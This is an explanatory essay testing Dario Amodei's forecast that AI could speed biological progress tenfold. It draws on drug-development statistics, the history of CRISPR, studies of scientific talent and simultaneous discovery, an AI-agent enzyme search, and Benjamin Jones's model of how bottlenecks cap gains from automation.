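# Returns to intelligence in science and medicine, and the physical and institutional limits on what AI can speed up

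## What returns to intelligence are, and how an idea becomes a treatment

Returns to intelligence are the gains in a task that come from more or better thinking while everything else the task needs stays fixed. They have become central to a debate about how far artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up medicine. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), argued that these returns are high enough in biology for AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Amodei previously worked in biology and neuroscience and now heads Anthropic, a company that builds and sells AI systems. Others expect much less. Better thinking doesn't make cells in a dish grow faster, and trials in patients can take years. The disagreement is hard to settle in general terms because thinking helps a lot with some of the steps between a scientific idea and a working medicine, and very little with others.

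### A marginal return on thinking

Economists define the marginal return to an input as the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has 100 planes, the 60th pilot puts one more plane in the air. A 101st pilot who flies just as well adds nothing, because planes are now the bottleneck, the input that limits the whole process however much the other inputs improve. Amodei proposed treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, over what timescale, and which other input is the bottleneck.

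Drug research offers one rough estimate of a marginal return, though on money rather than thinking. In a letter to lawmakers, the Congressional Budget Office (2025), which advises the US Congress, estimated the effect of a permanent 10% cut in spending on outside preclinical research (the work that comes before human trials) by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. The number of drugs ready to enter trials would fall by 4.5%. The office could not tell whether the projects that lost funding would have been better or worse than average, and the marginal return depends heavily on that.

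Intelligence is hard to measure as an input. Amodei uses the word to mean a general problem-solving ability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, and sets aside the dispute over whether that is one ability or several. For a laboratory, that dispute matters less than which kind of increase it gets. A smarter thinker might learn from one experiment what others need five to learn. More thinkers can take on more projects at once. A faster thinker can plan the next experiment in a minute but still has to wait a week for the cells to grow. A thinker who knows more may recall that somebody in another field has already run the experiment. A laboratory can get high returns from one of these and almost none from another. Extra speed helps least when waiting takes up most of the time, and extra thinkers help least under serial dependence, when one experiment has to finish before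 the next can begin.

The level of a capability is also easy to confuse with the rate of progress. An AI system could design molecules better than any chemist while the number of new drugs per year stayed the same.

Similarly, latency (the time one project takes from start to finish) can change independently of throughput (the number of projects completed per year). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approved 50 new drugs in 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and a drug takes about seven years on average to get from its first human trial to approval. If the industry ran twice as many equally good projects in parallel, it could get 100 approvals a year, but a drug would still take about seven years on average.

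### From self-improving machines to medicine

The question of returns to intelligence began with AI itself. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design a still smarter one, which could do the same in turn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) whether this loop would sustain itself. That depends on what he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to build better AI. He illustrated this with a nuclear reactor. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes.

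Yudkowsky's low case is more useful for medicine than his high case. In the low case, results grow only with the logarithm of effort, because the easy discoveries are made first and the space left to search is enormous. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then accomplish only logarithmically more than one. With base-10 logarithms, raising effort from 10 units to 10 million raises output from 1 to 7. In the high case, an AI improves itself quickly, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and builds molecular machinery out of the proteins they send back. Even then, the AI would have to wait for the laboratories, some of which, Yudkowsky noted, promised a turnaround of 72 hours.

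In a 2024 essay, Amodei shifted the question from AI that builds AI to AI that does science. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will change less than people imagine, because inputs other than intelligence will limit the gains outside computing.

### Powerful AI, and five things that limit it

The argument is about what Amodei calls powerful AI. In pure problem-solving, this system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials, directing people and running laboratory equipment, and it can work on a task by itself for days or weeks. Millions of copies run at once, together or separately, each reading and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), also by Amodei, repeats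 the definition in full.

AI that met this definition would increase the quality, number and speed of thinkers all at once, and with Nobel-level command of most fields it would also know more than any one scientist. A prediction about powerful AI therefore does not show which of these increases would produce the predicted effects. The definition also includes the power to get experiments done, a point Amodei insists on against biologists who picture AI as a tool for analysing data they already have. The record of narrower tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, is only indirect evidence about the claim.

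Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. Where the truth falls between them depends on the other inputs, and Amodei offers a list of five, presented as a guess:

- The speed of the outside world sets a floor, since cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another.
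- The need for data can leave thinkers stuck, as with particle physicists who have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity makes some systems unpredictable, because in a chaotic system small errors grow so fast that a huge increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws, trial requirements, habits and the behaviour of governments, hold back changes that would work technically.
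- Physical laws put some things out of reach altogether, such as travel faster than light or computation below a minimum energy per erased bit.

The categories overlap. In biology, Amodei says, slow experiments, a lack of clean data and the complexity of human metabolism are hard to separate, and human constraints come in later, in clinical trials. The categories also differ in how firm they are, and only the physical laws are absolute. Given time, clever people or machines might replace an animal experiment with one in a dish, build a bigger accelerator, or find a quicker way to run a trial. Returns to intelligence that look poor over one year could therefore look good over ten, and a fair amount of the disagreement about AI and medicine is probably about how long it takes to get around these limits.

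### The path of a drug

Most new drugs begin with a target, a molecule or process in the body that researchers have linked to a disease and hope to influence. Publicly funded research identifies many of these targets. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021) cites a finding that every drug the FDA approved between 2010 and 2016 drew in some way on NIH-funded research. Researchers then look for compounds that act on the target. Those worth pursuing become candidates, which the developer tests in cells and in several animal species for signs of benefit and harm. If the results look good enough, the company asks the FDA for permission to test the candidate in people.

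Phase 1 trials test different doses for safety in a small group, usually of healthy volunteers. When developers expect a drug to be highly toxic, they test it on patients from the start. Phase 2 trials enrol more people, all with the disease, and look for biological activity and side effects. Phase 3 trials are larger still and have to establish that the drug works. Their size depends heavily on the effect size, which is the drug's benefit relative to the variation between patients. A smaller effect takes more patients to distinguish from chance. The company then submits its results to the FDA, whose reviewers weigh safety against benefit. But seven of the 59 drugs that the FDA approved in 2018 had no Phase 3 trial.

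*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for these stages from 2000 to 2018, based on trial registries, FDA records and prices in trial contracts. The table shows the averages across all diseases. Because phases overlap, the times run from the start of one stage to the start of the next, or to approval in the last row. A company typically runs two or three trials in each phase.

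| Stage | Months | People per trial | Direct cost | Share that go on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preclinical tests | 31 | none | $12 million | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 17 | 51 | $7 million | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 27 | 235 | $21 million | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 26 | 630 | $89 million | 66% |
| FDA review | 16 | none | $3 million | 88% |

The months add up to nearly ten years, a little over seven of them from Phase 1 onwards. Multiplying the last four percentages gives a drug entering human trials about a 12.5% chance of approval. The Congressional Budget Office also reports about 12%, with recent estimates ranging from 10% to 14%. In one sample it describes, around 60 of every 100 drugs that entered Phase 1 reached Phase 2, just over 20 reached Phase 3 and about 12 were approved.

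*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026), a newer synthesis of published failure rates, gives a lower success rate. It found that about 91% of drugs entering trials in the 2000s and 2010s failed. Several of its authors belong to organisations that promote or develop NAMs, which are test methods that don't use animals, but the failure rates come from other people's publications. The synthesis takes a plain average over datasets that partly overlap, so the gap between a 9% success rate and a 12% one should not carry much weight.

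Approval rates vary far more between diseases than between estimates. The stage-by-stage rates from Sertkaya and colleagues imply that about 6% of cancer drugs entering Phase 1 reach approval, compared with 26% of drugs for blood disorders. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives a range from 3% to 45%, depending on the disease, the type of drug and the approval process.

The success rate and the timeline also depend on where the counting starts. The table implies a success rate of 8.5% from the start of preclinical testing. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, an article proposing a not-for-profit model for the industry, puts the odds for products still in research below 1%. The table's ten years exclude the basic science behind a target, which can take longer than all the later steps. In the Congressional Budget Office's model, the 10% cut in NIH funding took 12 years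 to have its full effect on the supply of drug candidates, and the full effect on approved drugs came only in the third decade.

Sertkaya and colleagues' estimates imply that failure and waiting make up four-fifths of the cost of developing a successful drug. The direct cost of one such drug, including safety studies after approval, was $173 million in 2018 dollars. Adding the cost of candidates that failed raised it to $516 million, and adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, at 11% a year, raised it to $879 million. Sertkaya and colleagues note that earlier estimates range from $314 million to $4.46 billion, depending on the diseases covered, the data and the modelling assumptions.

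Candidates fail at a higher rate in Phase 2 than at any other stage, and most failures in human trials have biological causes. Across 36 datasets, Filipova and colleagues attributed 77% of clinical failures to poor efficacy, safety problems or how the body handled the drug, and the rest to commercial and other reasons. They counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological, so the true biological share may well be higher.

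Approval does not guarantee that many patients take the drug. The record is more mixed than Amodei suggests when he holds that medicine does well here compared with other technologies, and that doctors and patients generally use a drug once it exists. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs that the FDA approved between 2004 and 2011, and only 49% ever made the top 3,000 in the sales ranking it used to test market success. Drugs for rare diseases can rank low and still do a great deal of good for very few people, but rare diseases are unlikely to explain all of the other 51%.

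If AI eliminated the 31 months of preclinical testing, a new drug would still need more than seven years, so latency would fall by about a quarter. If AI instead chose targets and candidates so well that 72% of drugs passed Phase 2, twice the share in the table, and the other rates stayed the same, the same number of entrants would produce twice as many approvals, but each drug would take as long as before. A drug with a very large benefit might also get through a smaller Phase 3, which would save both time and money. These estimates are only arithmetic on averages, and they don't show which steps better thinking would shorten, which is the central question in the dispute.

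## The argument that AI could speed up biological discovery tenfold

Amodei's forecast starts well before a drug reaches patients, with the discoveries that give biologists new things to try. Amodei argues that more and better thinking would greatly raise the rate of these discoveries, and that most other biological and medical progress grows out of them. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. About one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique for measuring living systems or changing them precisely, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
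2. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests skill rather than random search.
3. Researchers could have made many of the discoveries years earlier than they did.
4. Many came from cheap projects or afterthoughts that few people thought promising, so ingenuity seems to matter more than money.
5. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once.
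6. With far more talent of this kind, the discoveries would therefore come at least ten times as fast.

At ten times the usual pace, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century", and expects it to include the defeat of most diseases and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. The 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists. In a 2026 follow-up, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

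The figures in the argument (one discovery a year, more than half of progress, ten times the rate) are Amodei's estimates, which the essay presents as guesses. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the answer because he heads Anthropic, whose products include Claude Science, as Buntz (2026) noted. That interest is a reason to check each premise, though not to reject it.

Amodei is very sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up, because a century of progress in one year would need too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. Experiments take a minimum amount of time, and researchers have to repeat them a minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Yet Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least 100 years of progress per year. The two positions are compatible if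 the delay is fixed but the number of parallel projects isn't. If every discovery takes two years of unavoidable experiments, none can arrive in the first year, however many projects are under way, but a great many could arrive from the third year on.

### How much depends on tools

There is no agreed measure of biological progress, so the claim that a few discoveries drive more than half of it is hard to check. Citations offer some indirect support. *The Top 100 Papers* (Richard Van Noorden, Brendan Maher and Regina Nuzzo, 2014) reports that most of the 100 most-cited research papers describe experimental methods or software. The most cited, a 1951 paper describing a way to measure the protein in a solution, had more than 305,000 citations. But citations show how many people use a method, so a convenient protein test may get far more of them than its contribution to knowledge justifies.

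Even if the figure is right, it isn't enough to establish a tenfold speedup. Suppose the major discoveries supply half of all progress and their rate rises tenfold, while the other half continues at its old pace. Total progress then runs at 5.5 times the old rate, so ten years bring 55 years' worth instead of 100. That is still a large gain, and within Amodei's range. A full tenfold speedup would require the follow-up work to speed up as well. Amodei expects it to, because powerful AI would do nearly everything that biologists do, but the premises about rare talent don't support that expectation.

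Follow-up work can also take a long time. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a gene-editing tool. In 2012, they showed that they could aim it at a DNA sequence of their choice. British regulators approved the first treatment that uses it, for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, in November 2023.

### What CRISPR had to wait for

CRISPR is also Amodei's main example of a discovery that people could have made sooner. He writes that scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The dates are about right, but in the 1980s nobody knew that CRISPR had anything to do with immunity. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University, who were sequencing a neighbouring gene in the bacterium *E. coli*, reported in 1987 that a short stretch of DNA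 repeated at regular intervals, with a different sequence, now called a spacer, in each gap. Ishino's team did not know what any of it was for.

Eric Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016) covers the rest of the history. Critics accused Lander, whose institute was in a patent dispute over CRISPR, of playing down rivals' work, but their objections were mainly about credit and much less about the order of events. The last column of the table is a judgement about what was needed before each step could happen.

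| Year | Step | Mainly waiting for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1987 | Ishino's team notices the repeats | Luck, and DNA sequencing |
| 2003–2005 | Three groups match spacers to viruses and other invading DNA | Sequence data, then journals |
| 2007 | A team at the food company Danisco shows that new spacers make bacteria immune to a virus | The idea of immunity, then an experiment |
| 2008 | Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer show that the system targets DNA, and suggest using it for editing | Experiments |
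| 2011 | Emmanuelle Charpentier's team finds a second RNA that the system needs | RNA sequencing, and somebody to look |
| 2012 | Two groups programme the cutting enzyme, Cas9, in a test tube | The missing RNA, and an idea |
| 2013 | Several groups edit human cells | Working parts from 2012 |

Closing the longest gap, from 1987 to 2003, depended heavily on data. Francisco Mojica, a microbiologist at the University of Alicante, had found similar repeats in 20 species by 2000. In 2003, he compared 4,500 spacers with the sequences in public databases. Only 88, or 2%, resembled anything on record, and two-thirds of those matched viruses or other mobile DNA that can enter the microbes carrying the spacers. Even a brilliant biologist could hardly have made this comparison in 1987, eight years before anyone had sequenced a bacterium's complete genome.

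Some of the other delays look like failures of judgement. Four journals rejected Mojica's paper, which came out about 18 months after the finding. Somebody might have tried the comparison a year or two earlier. But Marraffini and Sontheimer saw the use for gene editing in 2008, so for the last four years the field had the idea but lacked a component. Better thinking could plausibly have saved several of the 25 years, but probably not most of them.

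Messenger RNA vaccines, another of Amodei's examples, support the claim better. Katalin Karikó struggled for years to win grants for the research behind them. In 2005, Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of RNA's building blocks greatly reduced the immune reaction against it, but other researchers took little notice. Even with this change, the vaccines needed a second invention, the fatty particles that carry RNA into cells.

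There is also direct evidence that useful connections can go unnoticed in the literature. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, read two sets of medical papers that almost never cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson's *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986) proposed treating Raynaud's with fish oil. A small controlled trial found a benefit in 1989, though only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. Current AI systems can read far more papers than Swanson could, so finding such connections is probably where they have the clearest advantage. It is unknown whether any of the remaining connections are as important as CRISPR or whether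 most would lead to modest advances like this one.

### Star scientists and simultaneous discovery

If major discoveries came from random search, the same people would seldom make several. Amodei's examples from neuroscience include a cluster of discoveries by researchers who had worked together. Karl Deisseroth and Edward Boyden collaborated on optogenetics, a way of switching nerve cells on and off with light. Deisseroth's laboratory later developed CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent, and Boyden's developed expansion microscopy, which swells a specimen so that an ordinary microscope can show finer detail. Feng Zhang worked on optogenetics as a student in Deisseroth's laboratory and later led one of the first teams to edit human cells with CRISPR. All three are very talented, but they also shared training, equipment and colleagues, so we can't tell from these examples how much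 of their success came from talent.

Roberta Sinatra, Dashun Wang and colleagues (2016) studied the question on a larger scale in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*. Their data included the publication records of 2,887 physicists with long careers. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence. A simple model fitted the careers well:

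citations of a paper after ten years = *Q* × *p*

*Q* describes the scientist and stays about the same throughout a career, while *p* describes the project and varies like a random draw. With the same *p*, a scientist with a *Q* of 3 gets three times as many citations as one with a *Q* of 1. Amodei's argument depends on lasting differences like this. But *p* also varies widely, so a scientist with an ordinary *Q* can still write a very influential paper, and the best scientists write plenty of forgettable ones. *Q* also includes anything lasting that brings in citations, such as a famous name, a rich laboratory or a steady supply of good students, so it isn't a measure of intelligence.

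The deaths of star scientists come closer to an experiment, because an unexpected death removes one person and leaves most other things in place. *Superstar Extinction*, by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010), compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly or early with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived on. The quality-adjusted output of the dead stars' co-authors fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. It fell most for those who worked on the topics most similar to the star's, which suggests that they were missing the star's ideas and not only the star's connections.

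In a later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined what happened to the fields of 452 stars who died early. Collaborators published much less in those fields afterwards. Other scientists published 8.6% more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Many of these scientists were new to the field. Apparently people with good ideas had stayed away while the star was alive, which fits Amodei's complaint that the scientific community can hold back promising work for years. The result fits less well with the idea that a field moves only as fast as its few best minds. Both studies measure the effect of losing one star, so they provide little evidence about the effect of adding a million.

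The record of simultaneous discovery is a bigger problem for the premise. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, examined 264 cases, 179 with two discoverers and the rest with three or more. CRISPR would add several more, since three groups connected the spacers to invading DNA in 2005, two groups programmed Cas9 in 2012, and several edited human cells within weeks of one another in early 2013. When independent teams make the same discovery within months of one another, no single mind was indispensable, and the discovery probably depended on something that had only recently become available to all of them.

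Merton's view still allows for genius. In about 400 papers and addresses by the physicist Lord Kelvin, he found at least 32 discoveries that other people had also made, but it had taken many other scientists to match them all. On this view, a genius does the work of many good scientists and gets some results sooner, but seldom finds anything that the others would never have found. Many artificial geniuses would then make each discovery earlier, by however long its necessary ingredients had already been available. For CRISPR in 2012, that was about a year. We can't calculate the average from lists of past discoveries, because they leave out any that somebody could have made in 1990 but nobody has made yet. Amodei believes there are hundreds of these.

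### Cheap projects and hindsight

Several famous discoveries began as cheap or unfashionable projects, but people tell these stories because the projects worked, and they rarely write about similar projects that found nothing. Suppose 10,000 cheap projects produce eight breakthroughs and 100 expensive ones produce two. Cheap projects then account for 80% of the breakthroughs, but an expensive project is 25 times as likely as a cheap one to produce a breakthrough. Judging whether ingenuity or money is the scarcer input requires knowing how many projects of each kind failed, and Amodei gives no figures for this.

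The premise gets some support from a study that was not limited to successful discoveries. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Small teams more often produced work that later authors cited without also citing what came before it, a sign that it had opened a new direction. Large teams more often developed existing ideas. However, team size is only a rough proxy for cost, because small teams in biology use many expensive resources that others paid for.

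Counting only the last step of a discovery greatly understates the resources it required. Amodei's own list of major discoveries includes genome sequencing, which owes much to the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $2.7 billion. Mojica made his 2003 comparison with little more than a computer and patience, but he relied on public databases that thousands of laboratories had spent years filling.

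### How many discoveries can proceed at once

Amodei says that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, are independent. That seems plausible for discoveries of about the same age. Optogenetics didn't depend on CRISPR, and neither depended on messenger RNA vaccines. It seems less plausible for discoveries spread over a century. CRISPR needed sequencing, and newer methods that change single letters of DNA needed CRISPR. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that Amodei offers as a proof of principle, was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over about half a century.

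Amodei's conclusion holds only if the chains of dependence between discoveries are short, and nobody seems to have measured them. If the next 100 major discoveries come in five layers, each of which needs tools from the layer before and takes two years of experiments even with unlimited talent, all 100 could arrive within ten years. With 20 such layers, they would take 40 years. Both cases are consistent with most discoveries being independent, because each discovery depends on only a few of the others.

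### A search by about 950 agents

Anthropic has started to test this argument. In spring 2026 it set up a research group with its own laboratory to see whether general AI models can speed up such discoveries. The first results appeared in September in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which links that aim directly to Amodei's essay.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a single brief to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. It worked as a set of agents, copies that carry out tasks by themselves. One agent planned and ran each task, and another reviewed it. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, with no human input, the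 agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review.

The result came from a detour in which an agent, reading raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The system, which Anthropic calls ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced repeats, and it lacks the genes that normally accompany CRISPR.

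Human scientists did all of the laboratory work, according to a company statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). They found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably do something. The scientists had not yet shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on those RNAs. Anthropic still described the function as unknown in a version of the announcement last changed in late October.

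Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that the team there had found the pattern before Claude did. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) dates the rival research to 2022, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports Mestre's statement that unpublished doctoral work described the pattern. Mestre had often discussed research with Claude, and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies it, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. If the two groups worked independently, ART is another simultaneous discovery. Claude would then have made in under a day an observation that specialists had also made, though the specialists presumably did much more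 in their four years than spot the repeats.

Either way, the search is decent evidence that AI can get a lot out of existing data. People would need far longer than a day to get from 200,000 clusters to 19 reports. The gain seems to have come mostly from speed and numbers, since the decisive step was to look at some DNA and notice that it repeated. But the search is one success from one of the group's first research programmes, which is not enough to estimate a rate.

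Most of the work after the search still has to be done in the laboratory. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* describes a post in which the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports his point. Ishino's team noticed the repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed what they were for until 2007. Research on ART should move faster, because biologists now have CRISPR as a model and much better instruments, though ART may turn out to have no use.

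Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains why AI's success at search may not carry over to the rest of biomedical discovery. In mathematics, a program can check a candidate solution with little computation, often immediately, so it helps to generate huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow and costly, and answers only part of the question. If AI produces 19 good leads a day and a laboratory can follow up 19 a year, laboratory capacity soon limits progress more than the supply of leads does.

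### Whether tenfold is too low

Other critics think Amodei underestimates AI. They say he imagines it reaching roughly the level of the best humans and staying there for 5 to 10 years, when it would more likely become far smarter, faster and more numerous. They argue that such systems could put more thought into a single bottleneck than humanity has ever put into any subject, and might build robots that run experiments around the clock or molecular machines that make today's laboratories obsolete. The critics don't need to know which of these would work to question whether anyone can be confident that none would.

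Amodei replies in a footnote that even self-improving AI would run into "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence", because other inputs would still limit the speed of progress. In another footnote he adds that a tamer future is better for society, since the pace he describes is already close to what people can absorb. That is a reason to want a slower pace, but it doesn't show that a faster one is impossible.

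The reply works only if the other inputs stay scarce, which the critics dispute. Amodei concedes that intelligence gets around most limits over time, so the two sides differ mainly about how long that takes. The critics seem right that nobody can rule out large shortcuts. But AI would have to develop the first ones with the cells, animals and laboratories that exist now, which makes Amodei's doubt about 100 years of progress in one year more convincing than his choice of ten as the multiplier. A vastly smarter biologist in 1987 could not have deduced what the CRISPR repeats were for, but might have decided to build faster sequencing machines and could then have found the answer well before 2003.

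## How bottlenecks cap the gain from better thinking

Amodei's essay lists the inputs that would limit powerful AI but doesn't calculate by how much. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, attempted the calculation in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, even infinitely productive machines speed up a field only modestly if they perform too few of its tasks. His reasoning extends a rule that computer engineers have used since 1967.

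### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that speeding up one part of a program helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Suppose a program runs for 90 minutes and spends 30 of them sorting data. If sorting becomes ten times as fast, the program takes 63 minutes, so it runs 1.43 times as fast as before. If sorting becomes instantaneous, the program takes 60 minutes and runs 1.5 times as fast. No further improvement in sorting can help, because the other 60 minutes remain. In general:

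speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/λ)

Here *p* is the share of the original running time that the improved part took, and λ is how many times faster that part now runs.

Unlike a program, a laboratory can move money between tasks. If analysing data becomes nearly free, the laboratory can spend the savings on more technicians. Jones's model allows for this, so it gives larger gains than Amdahl's law does.

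### Jones's model

The model treats research in a field as a large set of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. The fraction that machines do is the automation share. The amount of each task done depends on how much the laboratory spends on it and how productive the people or machines are. The rate of progress is an average of these amounts across all tasks.

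The complementarity parameter θ sets the kind of average, which greatly affects the result. Take two tasks, one at level 1 and the other at level 100. The ordinary average (θ = 1) is 50.5, the geometric average (θ = 0) is 10, and the harmonic average (θ = −1) is just under 2. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches 1, the level of the weaker task. So when θ is low, strength in one task does little to make up for weakness in another. Amdahl's law uses a harmonic average, with each part of the program weighted by its share of the work.

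Jones assumes that the laboratory has a fixed budget and spreads it across the tasks in whatever way gives the fastest progress. If machines become more productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress rises by this multiple:

η = [1 − *s* × (1 − λ^(−*b*))]^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ / (θ − 1)

- η is the new rate of progress divided by the old one.
- λ is the number of times more productive the machines have become.
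- *s* is the machines' share of research spending before the improvement.
- θ is the complementarity parameter, which is below zero in Jones's model.
- *b* is shorthand that turns θ into an exponent.

With θ = −1, *b* is one half and the formula simplifies to η = 1 / [1 − *s* × (1 − 1/√λ)]².

Pay accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones sets *s* at one third. Machines that are 1% better then raise the rate of progress by about a third of 1%. Machines ten times better multiply it by about 1.7, and machines 100 times better by about 2.0. The cap, reached with infinitely productive machines, is 2.25. At that rate, Amodei's 5 to 10 years would bring roughly 11 to 22 years of progress.

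The cap of 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5 each. The first follows from Amdahl's law, because a third of the work now takes no time. The second comes from taking the third of the laboratory's budget that used to pay for machines and spending it on the people doing the remaining tasks, who then get 1.5 times as much done.

Even this estimate is generous to AI, because smarter software doesn't make a centrifuge spin faster, and the third of spending that isn't pay also covers buildings and materials. If AI does only half of the non-human tasks and the rest don't change, the cap falls to 1.44.

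### Taking over tasks from people

So far people have kept all their tasks, and they are the main bottleneck. Powerful AI would take over many of those tasks. The table shows the resulting rate of progress under Jones's formula, as a multiple of the original rate. The calculation uses θ = −1 and starts with machines accounting for a third of spending and performing half of all tasks.

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better than before | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely better |
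| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Automation and productivity help far more together than separately. Machines that take over 90% of human tasks but are no better than today's only double the rate of progress. Infinitely productive machines that take over no new tasks also roughly double it. Combining the two can multiply the rate by as much as 225.

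A tenfold gain requires machines to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people now do, and at that threshold they would have to be infinitely productive. If they take over 60%, they need to be about 100 times better, and if they take over 80%, about ten times better. Jones applies this to Amodei's country of geniuses, writing that powerful AI will not bring a tenfold acceleration if θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks can't be done inside a computer.

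The requirement gets stricter if some equipment doesn't improve. Suppose half of today's machine tasks, such as spinning samples and imaging cells, stay as productive as they are now. Even if AI is infinitely good at everything else it does, in the model it must then take over about 78% of human tasks to produce a tenfold gain. Taking over 90% gives at most an 18-fold gain instead of 225-fold, and taking over all of them gives at most 36-fold.

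Amodei could accept this arithmetic, because he expects AI to do nearly everything that biologists do, which would put biology near the bottom of the table. The tenfold forecast is therefore consistent with the model. Whether it holds depends less on how clever the AI is than on how much of a biologist's work it can take over.

The averaging may apply a second time, across organs, because health depends on many of them. Jones points out that the failure of any one can be fatal, so a large increase in lifespan would require progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions together. After tenfold progress on half of these conditions, people could still die of the other half not much later than they do now. This affects Amodei's prediction of a doubled lifespan more than his prediction about the rate of discovery.

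### How strong the bottlenecks are

The caps are very sensitive to θ. If machines account for a third of spending and no new tasks are automated, infinitely productive machines give 2.25 times the progress at θ = −1, 3.4 times at θ = −0.5 and about 86 times at θ = −0.1. If θ is zero or above, there is no cap. θ matters much less for smaller improvements in machines. Machines that are ten times as productive give 1.7 times the progress at θ = −1 and 2.2 times at θ = 0. The exact strength of the bottlenecks therefore matters much more for the powerful AI that Amodei has in mind than for the AI tools of the next few years.

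The main estimate of θ comes from a 2019 study of scientific and inventive teams by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They used 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents to estimate how influential each person's work tended to be, then tested which kind of average of the members' scores best predicted the influence of the team's work. The less-cited members mattered more than the most-cited ones. θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields studied, and in the median field it was about −1, which corresponds to the harmonic average.

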